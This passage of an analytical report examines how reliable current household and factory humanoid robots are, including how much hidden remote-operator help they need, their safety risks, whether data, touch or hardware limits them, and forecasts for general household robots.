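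Sunday's result is harder to check against outside evidence. It fits the trend in earlier company reports, since Rivière and Denain cite success rates from Physical Intelligence of 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. But the academic tests are too small to confirm reliability at this level. A robot would have to succeed about 300 times in a row for a tester to be 95% confident that its success rate is above 99%. With ten runs per chore, a robot that fails once in a hundred attempts will usually show no failures.

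## How much human help do robots at work still need?

If a household robot does 20 chores a day and succeeds at each with probability p, someone has to deal with 20 × (1 − p) failures a day on average. With a 99% success rate, that is about one failure every five days.

| Success rate per chore | Failures |
|---|---|
| 56% (Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes) | About nine a day |
| 99% | One every five days |
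| 99.9% | One every fifty days |

Whether the robot saves work depends on how much human time those failures take up. Suppose a household has 20 chores a day, and each would take a person ten minutes, or 200 minutes in total. Each failure takes up 15 minutes of someone's time, because they have to clear up and then do the chore. If the robot succeeds 56% of the time, failures take up 132 minutes a day, so the household saves a little over an hour. At a 99% success rate, failures take up three minutes, and the household saves more than three hours.

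This assumes the robot reports its failures. If it doesn't, someone has to check every chore, and at two minutes per check the 56% robot saves only 28 minutes a day. If the robot takes three times as long as a person and someone must watch it constantly, the household spends ten hours watching to avoid about three hours of housework, so it would lose time even if the robot never failed.

Success rates in tests don't measure this supervision. The number of interventions and the human time they take are more useful measures. With the same numbers, a remote operator working an eight-hour shift could look after at most three robots at 56%, but 160 at 99%. In practice, the operator could look after fewer, since many households would want their robots to work at the same time, for example after dinner.

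### NEO

Rivière and Denain found that companies use robots commercially for navigation tasks such as delivering food, but not for most industrial and household tasks. The household robots now on offer usually come with human help.

The best-known is NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, which opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000 or $499 a month. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published in April, customers booked a full year's production of 10,000 robots in five days, though a booking required only a refundable $200 deposit. 1X promised to ship the first robots to customers in 2026 but was giving priority to its own staff, who would test them at home. In November 2026, the Czech technology site SMARTmania wrote that the first American deliveries were still to come.

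1X says NEO will arrive with basic autonomy. In the company's videos, it takes a mug from someone and carries it to the kitchen, waters a plant and puts away dishes. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives a more modest example, opening a door, and suggests that tasks longer than 30 seconds are probably too much for it. According to Fortune (2025), the owner would need help from a 1X employee for vacuuming or cleaning a bathroom. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that when The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, a person wearing a VR headset controlled every task.

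NEO was slow even with a person controlling it. In an early press test that SMARTmania describes, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Sunday's Memo takes about as long to fold a garment without an operator.

In January 2026, 1X introduced a model meant to reduce the need for operators. It generates a short video of the task and converts it into movements. Computing five seconds of movement takes 12 seconds, so a minute of movement would take nearly three and a half minutes if the robot waited for each calculation.

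For anything NEO can't do, the owner can book a session with an "expert", a 1X employee in the United States who sees through the robot's cameras and controls it with a VR headset. The owner has to approve each session, and lights on the robot's head change colour while the expert is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the images and to let owners mark rooms as off limits. NEO also stays out of those rooms when it works on its own, so the owner has to do any chores there.

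Booked sessions suit jobs that the owner knows in advance are too hard for NEO, such as preparing for dinner guests. They are less useful for unexpected failures, such as a dropped plate. The owner will probably have to handle most of those, and how often they happen will matter more than how many skills NEO lists.

### Cleaning services

Tau Robotics, a start-up in San Francisco, sends robots to clean people's homes, with human pilots controlling them remotely. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) describes how a reporter for MIT Technology Review tried the service, at first without saying that they were a journalist. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the pilot's equipment. The second visit went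 better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

Tau charged $30 for that hour with one robot. By November 2026, it had completed a couple of hundred cleanings and charged $60 for a weekly visit from two robots or $100 for a single visit. For many tasks, including making beds and folding laundry, the pilot performs the movements and the robot copies them.

Cornelia Weinzierl, one of Tau's founders, told the magazine that the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help. Her co-founder Alexander Koch had earlier said that the robot didn't know where to vacuum and that people mostly directed this, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. The software may have improved in between, or both founders may have been right if a person chooses the spot and the software then moves the vacuum cleaner.

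Gatsby, another San Francisco service, charges $150 for a cleaning that typically takes about three hours. Fox News' *Humanoid robot cleans first US apartment* reports the company's claim that its robot cleaned a whole apartment "on its own", with no human cleaner inside. Gatsby also says that remote operators can handle the harder tasks, so the robot may have had help from someone outside the apartment.

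A robot hired to clean a home in Shenzhen came with two people, a housekeeper and an engineer. A reporter had booked the three-hour cleaning for The Straits Times' *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*. The robot, a wheeled model from X Square Robot called Quanta X1 Pro, straightened two chairs, put away two pairs of shoes, folded four garments, cleared some rubbish and wiped a table, but left breadcrumbs behind. Trousers and a cardigan took nearly nine minutes each to fold, and blouses took about half as long. While the robot worked, the housekeeper cleaned the rest of the flat.

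The engineer intervened at least five times. He helped the robot over the raised threshold, fixed a loose wire twice, adjusted the internet connection and pulled out a full rubbish bag that had got stuck. Only the stuck bag would have counted as a failure in an ordinary test of chores, although the robot could not have worked without the other four interventions.

X Square said it had served nearly 200 homes. One visit can't show what is typical, but chief executive Wang Qian says in iDNES.cz's *Roboti se trénují na domácí práce* that the robot sometimes puts slippers in the kitchen or stops halfway through wiping a table, and that an employee takes over remotely whenever it fails.

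### GigaAI's hundred homes

GigaAI, a Chinese company, has announced a free trial of its wheeled household robot, SeeLight S1, in 100 homes in Wuhan. People's Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* reported in June 2026 that the trial would begin in the third quarter. Global Times' *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* says the first 100 robots had already entered household testing, but also that trials in real households would open in the third quarter. Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers* says the first 100 robots would go to employees' homes, and other homes in Wuhan would follow in the first half of 2027. The Straits Times also puts the public trial in 2027. Employees were probably meant to test the robots first, and it is unclear whether any other household has had one yet.

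In the published demonstration, set in a model apartment, the robot responded to a spoken command by fetching bread, heating fried chicken in a microwave and serving breakfast, all in under eight minutes. That is reasonably fast for a household, but the robots had trained in the apartment for up to a month, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how they would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

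Global Times also reports that users of robot housekeeping services described robots working much more slowly. Tidying four books could take more than five minutes and folding one garment more than ten, and a robot sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug. Global Times does not say which company's robots these were. The folding times are close to those of X Square's robot in Shenzhen, so they may not be for GigaAI's robots.

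### Totes and car parts

Most humanoid robots work in places that are easier to prepare than a home. The bank Barclays estimates that about 15,000 were deployed in 2025, 90% of them in industrial settings, CBS News reports.

In one of the longest deployments, a two-legged robot called Digit moves totes, the standard plastic boxes that hold goods, at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Its maker, Agility Robotics (2026), says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes since June 2024. That averages roughly 120 a day, counting every day until the announcement in late October 2026. A worker moving one tote a minute would do this in two hours. The average may include a slow start and long idle periods, and Agility does not say how many robots shared the work.

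BMW tested another humanoid, Figure 02, at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, during a ten-month pilot in 2025. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. According to BMW, as cited by Market Business News, it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped to produce more than 30,000 cars. That is about one part every 50 seconds.

At that pace, a robot that placed 99% of parts correctly would fail about every 83 minutes, and one that placed 99.9% correctly would fail about every 14 hours. A factory therefore needs a higher success rate per movement than a home does, but its engineers can remove much of the variety that makes a home difficult. BMW also installed extra safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage. Agility's announcement does not describe what GXO changed in its warehouse.

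The totals come from the companies that make or use the robots. They are good evidence that a humanoid can repeat one job for months, but they measure output, not how often a worker had to pick up a dropped part or restart the robot. Agility also published its total while preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to present its robots favourably.

### What the remote operator produces

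When an operator folds a customer's shirt by remotely controlling a robot, the company can keep a recording for imitation learning. 1X says every expert session improves NEO's underlying model, though owners can refuse to share their data. Tau also trains its models on recordings from its cleanings. X Square charges the same 149 yuan for a visit with or without the robot, because it wants data from many different homes.

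Because of this second role, the amount of human help is hard to interpret. A company may have a person do a chore that its software could have attempted, because it wants a clean demonstration. It may also leave the software in charge for longer than the customer would like, to find out where it fails. Two equally capable robots could therefore receive very different amounts of help. Comparing them would require knowing what share of the time a person controlled the movements, how often somebody took over unexpectedly, and whether anyone was watching the rest of the time.

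Videos of robots at work rarely show how much human help they get, since the operator is somewhere else. A customer's TikTok video of Tau's robot cleaning her home gained 4.1 million views with a caption saying only that a robot had come to clean. She explained in a second video that a person had controlled it completely, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?*. She saw this as an advantage because the operator earned money without having to travel.

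Companies haven't always been as open about human help. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. People controlled part of this remotely, but Elon Musk did not mention it on stage, SMARTmania notes. It is also hard to tell from a robot's movements whether a person is controlling it, because a policy trained on teleoperated demonstrations learns to move as its operators did. Sometimes only a fault reveals the operator, as when a Tesla robot collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected.

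### Safety around people

A remote operator may also have to keep people safe. Koch told CBS News that Tau's technicians watch for people who get too close to the robot. If something goes wrong, they can switch it to a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor. Before Tau can do without technicians, its software has to handle this safety monitoring as well as the cleaning.

Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, said in the same article that he would not want a humanoid anywhere near a small child. He warned that humanoids are heavier than they look and can fall, and that one may hit someone while thrashing to get up. They can also pinch a person who tries to lift them.

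NEO weighs only 30 kilograms and has a soft body, but it is 1.68 metres tall. If a stiff pole of length L tips over from upright, its top reaches the floor at a speed of

v = √(3gL)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a pole of NEO's height, this is about seven metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A robot that bends its knees or puts out a hand would land more gently.

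The risk of falling also complicates emergency stops. Engineers can usually make a factory arm safe by stopping it, but a two-legged robot can't stay upright without its motors. GigaAI's robot has wheels, so it can stop without toppling, and its sensors are supposed to freeze it as soon as it touches a child or a pet. That stop comes only after contact, and it may not be safe if the robot is holding a hot frying pan.

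Limits on force reduce the harm from contact. NEO's motors pull on synthetic tendons, which SlashGear says limit the force it can exert by accident. But it can lift 70 kilograms, so its software has to distinguish a heavy load from a trapped hand. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work alongside people, sets separate limits for each part of the body, including 65 newtons of sustained force on the face and 140 on the hand. At the speed and stiffness in the earlier example of a glass touching the dishwasher rack, an arm would exceed the limit for the face in less than a tenth of a second. The limits were also meant for adults at work, and homes have children and frail people.

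ISO has had a safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, since 2014. It covers mobile servant robots but predates the current humanoids and their learned policies. In 2025, an ISO group was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial, not household, robots that have to balance actively. Agility says its next model, Digit 5, is designed to work safely close to people, with the first customers due to get access in 2027. GXO's two new sites will start with the current model, Digit 4.

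## Is the main obstacle data, touch or hardware?

A robot may drop a wet plate because it has had too little practice with wet plates, because it cannot feel the plate start to slide, or because its fingers are too weak or slow to stop it. Roboticists explain robots' general clumsiness in the same three ways, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

For the chores that robots now attempt in homes, the evidence suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of data, since pretraining on recordings of people raised the success rate of Figure's robot from 9% to 56%. Touch probably matters more for jobs that involve delicate contact, while hardware mainly limits a robot's speed and working life.

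### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known case for the data explanation comes from Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything in the training data of a large vision-language model. He doesn't show the arithmetic, but typical figures give a similar result. Suppose the data consists of 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and each token is three quarters of a word. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes

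15 × 10^12 × 0.75 / 240 ≈ 4.7 × 10^10 minutes, or about 89,000 years.

This reader never sleeps. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need three times as long.

Robots need video matched with motor commands, and the largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of it. Most of this data comes from teleoperation. Goldberg told The Robot Report for *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of this work produce only eight hours of data. If the world keeps adding one year of data per year, robots will catch up with language models in 100,000 years.

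That conclusion depends heavily on assuming a constant rate. If collection doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data during the 17th year. The starting point is also higher now, since Physical Intelligence trained π∗0.6 on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, at least two years' worth.

It is also unclear how much data a robot needs. Goldberg expects robots to need more data than language models do because physical work is more complex. However, a child can clear a table after only ten years of experience, so a better learning method could need far less data.

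Hours are a poor measure of training data. Market Business News cites an industry count of five million industrial robots in operation in 2025. If they all worked around the clock, they could record 100,000 years of data in about a week. But Goldberg points out that most of them repeat the same weld or spray the same paint, so the recordings would contain little variety.

Research by Fanqi Lin and colleagues, summarised in The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*, supports his emphasis on variety. They used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials. Performance kept improving as they added new places and objects, but more demonstrations in the same setting eventually made little difference.

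### Robots that earn their data

Goldberg proposes selling robots that do a narrow job well enough to be useful, and recording them at work. He would make them reliable from the start by combining learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", such as motion planning and explicit geometry. The recordings would then help improve the robots and teach them similar tasks. He cites as examples Waymo's driverless taxis and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded.

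Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data. If those are years of operation, each machine handled about 520 packages an hour. Goldberg says the machines drop a package a few times an hour, and three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%. Ambi has since used the data to help its robots stack packages, a very different task from sorting.

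This is a sound way to build a business, but it won't close the gap by itself. Ambi collects about five and a half years of data a year, and at that rate it would need about 18,000 years to collect 100,000 years of data. Closing the gap would require far more working robots, and they would have to move from handling packages to handling things like wet plates and napkins. Nobody has yet shown that robots can get that far through a series of small steps between similar tasks.

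### Why simulation works better for walking

Goldberg calls simulation notoriously unreliable for manipulation, although he agrees that it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. Simulation seems to offer a faster solution because thousands of simulated robots can practise at once and the software records every motor command.

A walking robot mainly has to control its own body, and its makers know that body's weight and dimensions. Its feet usually touch hard ground, and if one lands a centimetre out of place, the next step can correct it. Developers can also randomly vary the friction and masses in the simulator so that the policy learns to tolerate the simulator's inaccuracies.

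A robot handling a plate depends much more on unmeasured properties of the plate. Goldberg lists constantly changing contacts between edges and surfaces, tiny deformations, and friction that depends on microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

The plate shows how much friction matters. Suppose it weighs five newtons, about half a kilogram, and the robot holds it upright between two fingers. If each finger squeezes with a force N and the coefficient of friction is μ, friction can support a weight of up to 2μN. To hold the plate, the robot therefore needs

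N ≥ 5 / (2μ)

Each finger has to squeeze a dry plate (μ = 0.5) with at least five newtons and a soapy one (μ = 0.2) with at least 12.5. A policy trained only on dry plates in a simulator might use seven newtons and drop the soapy plate.

If the simulator varies friction at random, the robot could learn to squeeze every object with 13 newtons. That force would work for plates, but it could crush a strawberry. To use the right force each time, the robot has to notice when an object begins to slip, and it can learn this in simulation only if the simulator reproduces slipping accurately.

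Soft objects are even harder to simulate. A towel can bend anywhere and touch itself, so a small error early in a simulated fold can produce a very different shape. A policy trained on such folds may learn to correct wrinkles that real towels don't have and fail to correct the ones they do.

### Recording people instead of robots

People handle plates and towels every day, so companies are trying to train robots on recordings of them doing it. Goldberg notes that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but considers it unreliable for this purpose because software can't accurately recover finger movements from flat images.

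Figure therefore began to collect its own. In September 2025, Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, a company that owns more than 100,000 homes. Figure trained a network on first-person video from some of these homes, without any robot demonstrations, and its robot learned to walk through cluttered rooms to a place that someone named. But the network only had to set the robot's walking speed and direction, so this is weak evidence about how much manipulation a robot can learn from video.

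Index, which supplied the pretraining data for Helix 2.5, is much larger and includes manipulation. Figure pays people to record the videos, and they had uploaded over 16 million by the time Figure announced Index. Every 1,000 hours of video contain, on average, 373 different tasks and 116 different environments.

By September 2026, Index was gaining about 35 minutes of video every second, 智东西 reports. In *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, Леви puts the number of active participants at more than 86,000 a week. That is about four hours of video per participant a week, which is plausible.

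Thirty-five minutes is 2,100 seconds, so Index gains 2,100 years of video a year. To match Goldberg's figure, it would need

100,000 / 2,100 ≈ 48 years.

Figure also says it is on track to grow a hundredfold. If that applied to the amount of video, Index would add 100,000 years' worth in under six months.

But an hour of video can't replace an hour of robot data. Figure removes poor, fraudulent and repetitive uploads before training, so it has less usable video than it collects. The remaining video shows how a hand moved, but contains no motor commands or direct measurements of force. Human fingers also differ from the robot's in length, strength and number of joints.

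### How much is an hour of human video worth?

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to measure this with Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks, with one camera on the head and one on each wrist. Software estimated the path of each hand. The researchers trained the model on equal parts of the human data and robot recordings of a similar task, and tested it on something only the people had demonstrated.

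| What only the people had demonstrated | Score without human video | Score with human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying the top of a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new kinds of object from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores are whole-task success rates, while the others give credit for each object. All four improved, but only because π0.5 had already been pretrained on varied robot data. When Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models that had little or no robot pretraining, human video did not help, and it may have hurt performance on the dresser task.

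They also compared human video with a similar amount of data from the robot itself. The video was nearly as useful for the eggs and the dresser, but for clearing the table, the robot reached 65% with robot data and only 25% with human video. So how much robot data an hour of human video can replace may depend on the task.

The researchers found it hard to tell from video how far a person's hand was open around an object, so they left this out of the human data. The model therefore learned from the video where to move its hands and what to do next, but it learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone.

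Figure's results seem to contradict the finding that human video helps only after varied robot training. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"* explains that Figure started Helix 2.5 from random weights and pretrained it on Index alone. But the experiments differ greatly in scale. Every 24 seconds, Index gains 14 hours of video, as much as Kareer and colleagues recorded. A very large amount of human video may make up for a lack of robot experience, although Figure still needed task-specific training afterwards.

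### Figure's scaling law

Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of human data and the quality of the resulting robot model. It pretrained four models of the same size on increasingly large parts of Index, with the largest part eight times the size of the smallest, and gave them all the same training for the robot's tasks. It then measured how accurately each model predicted the next actions in recordings the model had not seen.

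The prediction error fell smoothly with every doubling of the data. According to 华尔街见闻, Figure predicted the largest model's error from the smaller runs and was off by 0.54% of the total change across the eightfold range.

If the trend continues, Figure can estimate how much more data will reduce prediction error before paying for it. But the trend covers only an eightfold increase in data, or three doublings, and lower prediction error does not necessarily mean fewer failed tasks. In many recordings, the hand spends most of its time moving through the air, so a model could get better at predicting those movements while still misjudging the moment when the fingers close around a plate.

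Zheng, Niu and colleagues at Nvidia offer some evidence that better predictions do lead to better performance on real tasks. They also pretrained on human video, and found that predictable improvements in the model correlated with better manipulation by robot hands with 22 degrees of freedom. After further training on matching human and robot recordings of tasks such as folding a towel, the robot could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and a set of human demonstrations.

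### Gloves

Another option is for the person to wear a sensor glove. The glove can measure pressure, and it can measure finger movement directly, even when an object hides the fingers from the camera. If the glove has the same shape as the robot's hand, the wearer has to do the job with the fingers the robot has, so the recording needs less conversion.

Sunday, the maker of Memo, collects data with its Skill Capture Gloves. Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy* reports that people have worn them in more than 500 households. That number is small compared with Index's participant count, but each hour of glove data should contain more of what a robot needs.

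Kareer and colleagues object that devices such as gloves make it difficult to work naturally. A head-mounted camera is less of a burden, so more people are likely to wear one for longer. The choice therefore depends on whether the extra measurements from gloves are worth more than the extra hours of video from cameras. A company could test this by spending the same budget on each and comparing the resulting robots on the same chores.

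### Brooks's case for touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, Rodney Brooks argues that companies relying on video are collecting the wrong data, however much of it they get, and he singles out Figure and Tesla. His argument starts with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When she tries again with anaesthetised fingertips, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes about four times as long.

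She had lost only the sense of touch at her fingertips, and could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. Brooks cites an estimate that the hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. A video doesn't record these signals, or those from the sensors that measure the stretch of the muscles and the tension in the tendons.

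Supporters of video can reply that learning from large amounts of data has repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human insight. Brooks answers that the famous successes depended on insight too. Speech recognition, for example, built on decades of research by telephone engineers into which parts of a sound people need in order to understand it. Image recognition used cameras and a network design inspired by the visual cortex, and language models could use writing. In each case, people already had a way to record, store and reproduce the relevant signal elsewhere, but they have no comparable technology for touch.

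The match experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster and more reliable, but the woman did eventually light the match with numb fingertips. She had also relied on touch all her life and had very little practice without it. A robot that has never had a sense of touch might learn to rely on other signals. For years, surgeons operating through robots that gave them little or no sensation of touch have judged the tension in a thread by watching the tissue move.

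### What robots do with and without touch

Robots without touch sensors in their fingers have already done more than Brooks's argument suggests. He used his colleague Benjie Holson's challenges to illustrate what robots couldn't do, but in the Robot Olympics three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about half the time.

This doesn't directly refute Brooks, because the company trained its robots on teleoperation as well as video. Joint positions also provide a crude sense of contact. If the software commands a gripper to close completely and it stops four centimetres short, it is probably holding something. But the robots turned a key in a lock with far fewer than 17,000 receptors.

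In a passage that Brooks quotes, Holson explained why some chores are easier than they look. Teleoperated robots have little control over individual fingers, no sense of touch and a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. That is enough for towels and T-shirts, because the robot can pinch the cloth and see whether it has hold of it. The chores with the best results in 2026 are therefore mostly ones where touch matters least. Memo's 99.1% for folding clothes is weak evidence that it could handle strawberries, where touch matters more.

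Figure has meanwhile added touch through Helix 02's fingertip sensors. Figure says the robot can pick out single pills and push a precise volume from a syringe. However, the robot also has new palm cameras, which let it see objects that its hand hides from the head cameras. Because Figure added touch and the palm cameras together, these demonstrations can't show how much each contributed.

Index can't provide the missing touch data, since it consists of video. A robot can learn how a wet plate feels only from its own fingers or from a person wearing sensors. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's and record what they touch, while the wearer feels some of the resistance in the joints. Every hour of such data requires a person and a robot hand, so this method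 has the same slow collection that Goldberg complains about. If Brooks is right about touch, the data gap is larger than Goldberg's calculation suggests.

### Hands, wear, batteries and price

Even with perfect data, a robot needs a hand that doesn't break. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Factories mostly use suction cups or grippers with two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. In The Investor's Podcast's *THE REAL ROBOTICS TIMELINE W/ KEN GOLDBERG*, Goldberg says these simple grippers often work better than hands that imitate ours.

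A simple gripper could clear the five dishes from the kitchen table, but it would struggle to turn a plate around without putting it down. More joints would help, though each one adds motors, cables and other parts that can fail. The best trade-off depends on how many different jobs the robot has to do, and embodied hard AI requires a robot that can do almost any job.

There is little public evidence of how long humanoids last. The robot that BMW tested ran for about 1,250 hours, and Sacra's *figure ai* identifies the forearm and wrist electronics as the main reliability lesson. A household robot that worked 200 minutes a day would reach 1,250 hours in just over a year. Owners would expect a machine that costs as much as a car to last much longer.

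Battery life looks like a less serious obstacle. Figure rated the battery of its latest robot, the Figure 03, at 2.3 kilowatt-hours and about five hours of work. A robot that took ten hours to do a day's housework, as in the earlier example, would have to recharge once partway through. That is inconvenient, but robot vacuum cleaners already recharge partway through jobs.

Robot prices are also unlikely to fall as quickly as computer prices did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that a machine has to be big and strong enough to move real loads. Today's robots may be about four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four, but not exponentially.

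Raising the success rate could lower the cost of each hour saved almost as much as Brooks's fourfold price cut. NEO costs $499 a month. In the example of a household with 20 chores a day, a robot that succeeds 56% of the time saves about 34 hours of human time a month, at about $15 an hour. At 99%, it saves about 98 hours, at about $5 an hour. Price is therefore not the main obstacle at present, though it will matter more once the software works.

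### How to tell the explanations apart

The simplest way to test the hardware is to have a skilled person control it. If the person can load the dishwasher using the robot's hands and cameras, the hardware is good enough for that job, and the problem lies in the software or its training. Teleoperated robots already clean apartments and fold shirts, so current hardware can do much housework, though often slowly. A failure is harder to interpret because the controls may be at fault, since an operator who can't feel a plate might drop it even if the robot's fingers are excellent.

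To separate the effect of data from that of touch, researchers could repeat the match experiment on a robot. They would train one policy with fingertip readings and another without them, on the same recordings of a job such as loading wet plates. Switching off the sensors after training would not be enough, because the policy would have learned to depend on them. They would then repeat the comparison with two, four and eight times as much data.

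If a lack of data is the main problem, both policies should keep improving and the difference between them should shrink. If touch is the main problem, the policy without touch should stop improving while it still drops plates, and the policy with touch should keep improving. If both stop improving at the same level and a skilled operator with good force feedback does no better, the robot probably needs new hands.

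Figure could run a simpler version of this test with the four models from its scaling experiment by testing them in the same homes and separating failures that involve a bad grip or a slip from the rest. Training on more human video should reduce the other failures, but if Brooks is right, it will barely reduce those involving grip or slips.

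## When could embodied hard AI arrive?

If recordings of people are enough to make robots reliable, embodied hard AI could arrive much sooner than if robots first need a sense of touch or better hands. Forecasts vary widely because nobody knows yet which is true, and because forecasters are predicting different things. The best-known forecasts of general AI either leave out physical work or reduce it to a single assembly job.

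### What forecasters mean by general AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in "every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of each job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

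The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

These dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives this century. Someone who held exactly the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

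0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and would not reach 50% until about 2057.

The experts may also be too cautious about software. They expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability on METR's benchmark. METR had already listed a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

This definition covers only non-physical work, so 2050 is not a forecast for embodied hard AI. Embodied hard AI could conceivably arrive earlier, because a robot that does ordinary jobs doesn't have to outperform the best lawyers and accountants.

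The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about when the "first general AI system" will arrive, and its criteria include a body. The system must show "general robotic capabilities" by assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions. It must also pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, answer expert questions in many subjects and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. In February 2026 the median forecast was April 2033, according to a copy of the question page on Longterm Wiki.

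The Ferrari test requires more precision than folding a towel because the kit has many small parts. But it is much easier than housework in that a single successful demonstration is enough. A robot could fail 99 times and pass on the hundredth attempt, and it would not need any experience of kitchens.

Metaculus also asks about a "weakly general" system in *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, which has no robotic test. At different times, Metaculus's question list has shown medians of September 2027 and August 2028 for the weakly general system, and of November 2030 and October 2032 for the general one. The gap of three or four years does not necessarily show how much extra time robots need.

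However, the stricter question also has a harder conversation test and adds the expert and programming questions. The weaker question has its own requirements, such as learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited practice. Each date depends on whichever requirement a system meets last. If forecasters expected a robot to build the Ferrari in 2029 but thought nobody would organise the two-hour conversation test until 2032, the gap between the dates would be just as large.

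80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the stricter definition too demanding because it includes robotics, which lags behind, and too lenient because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific insights. The article also suggests that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters considered the same definition and gave a median estimate of a 25% chance by 2048, so definitions explain only part of the disagreement.

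### From one demonstration to millions of robots

Forecasts about robots usually concern one stage on the way to widespread household use. Someone first has to demonstrate a robot with a broad range of skills. Robots then have to become reliable in unfamiliar homes, cheap enough for ordinary households and available in large numbers.

One of the closest forecasts for a first demonstration of embodied hard AI is Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. In June 2026, its median was August 2030. Only 19 people had contributed, and building a computer requires precision more than a broad range of skills.

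Forecasts for reliable robots are later. Metaculus (2024) asks when somebody will develop a reliable, general household robot. In October 2025 the median answer was August 2032, and the middle half of the forecast ran from April 2029 to June 2038. The median for a robot that can change a diaper was 2041. The extra nine years seem reasonable, because babies wriggle and a robot can't practise on them until it is already safe.

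The Metaculus household forecast, to which only 53 people contributed, implies roughly a 30% chance of success before 2030. Two months later, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance at 49% in *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st*. Neither figure comes from a survey of roboticists.

Forecasters are more confident about price. By July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would cost less than $20,000 before 2030, up from about 45% the previous October. Bank of America estimates that the parts of a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). Western companies were still spending $90,000 to $100,000 on each pilot robot.

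The bank also expects annual shipments to rise from 90,000 humanoids in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. At a steady growth rate, that totals about 2.4 million robots over the five years, including those in factories. But Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) had a median of 3.47 million for domestic tasks alone before 2031, so at least one of these forecasts must be badly wrong.

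Forecasters expect cheap robots before reliable ones, which makes sense because the price question doesn't require reliability. 1X already sells NEO for $20,000, with a human operator for the hard jobs. Techstrong (2026) describes the industry as "scaling bodies faster than it is proving autonomous labor".

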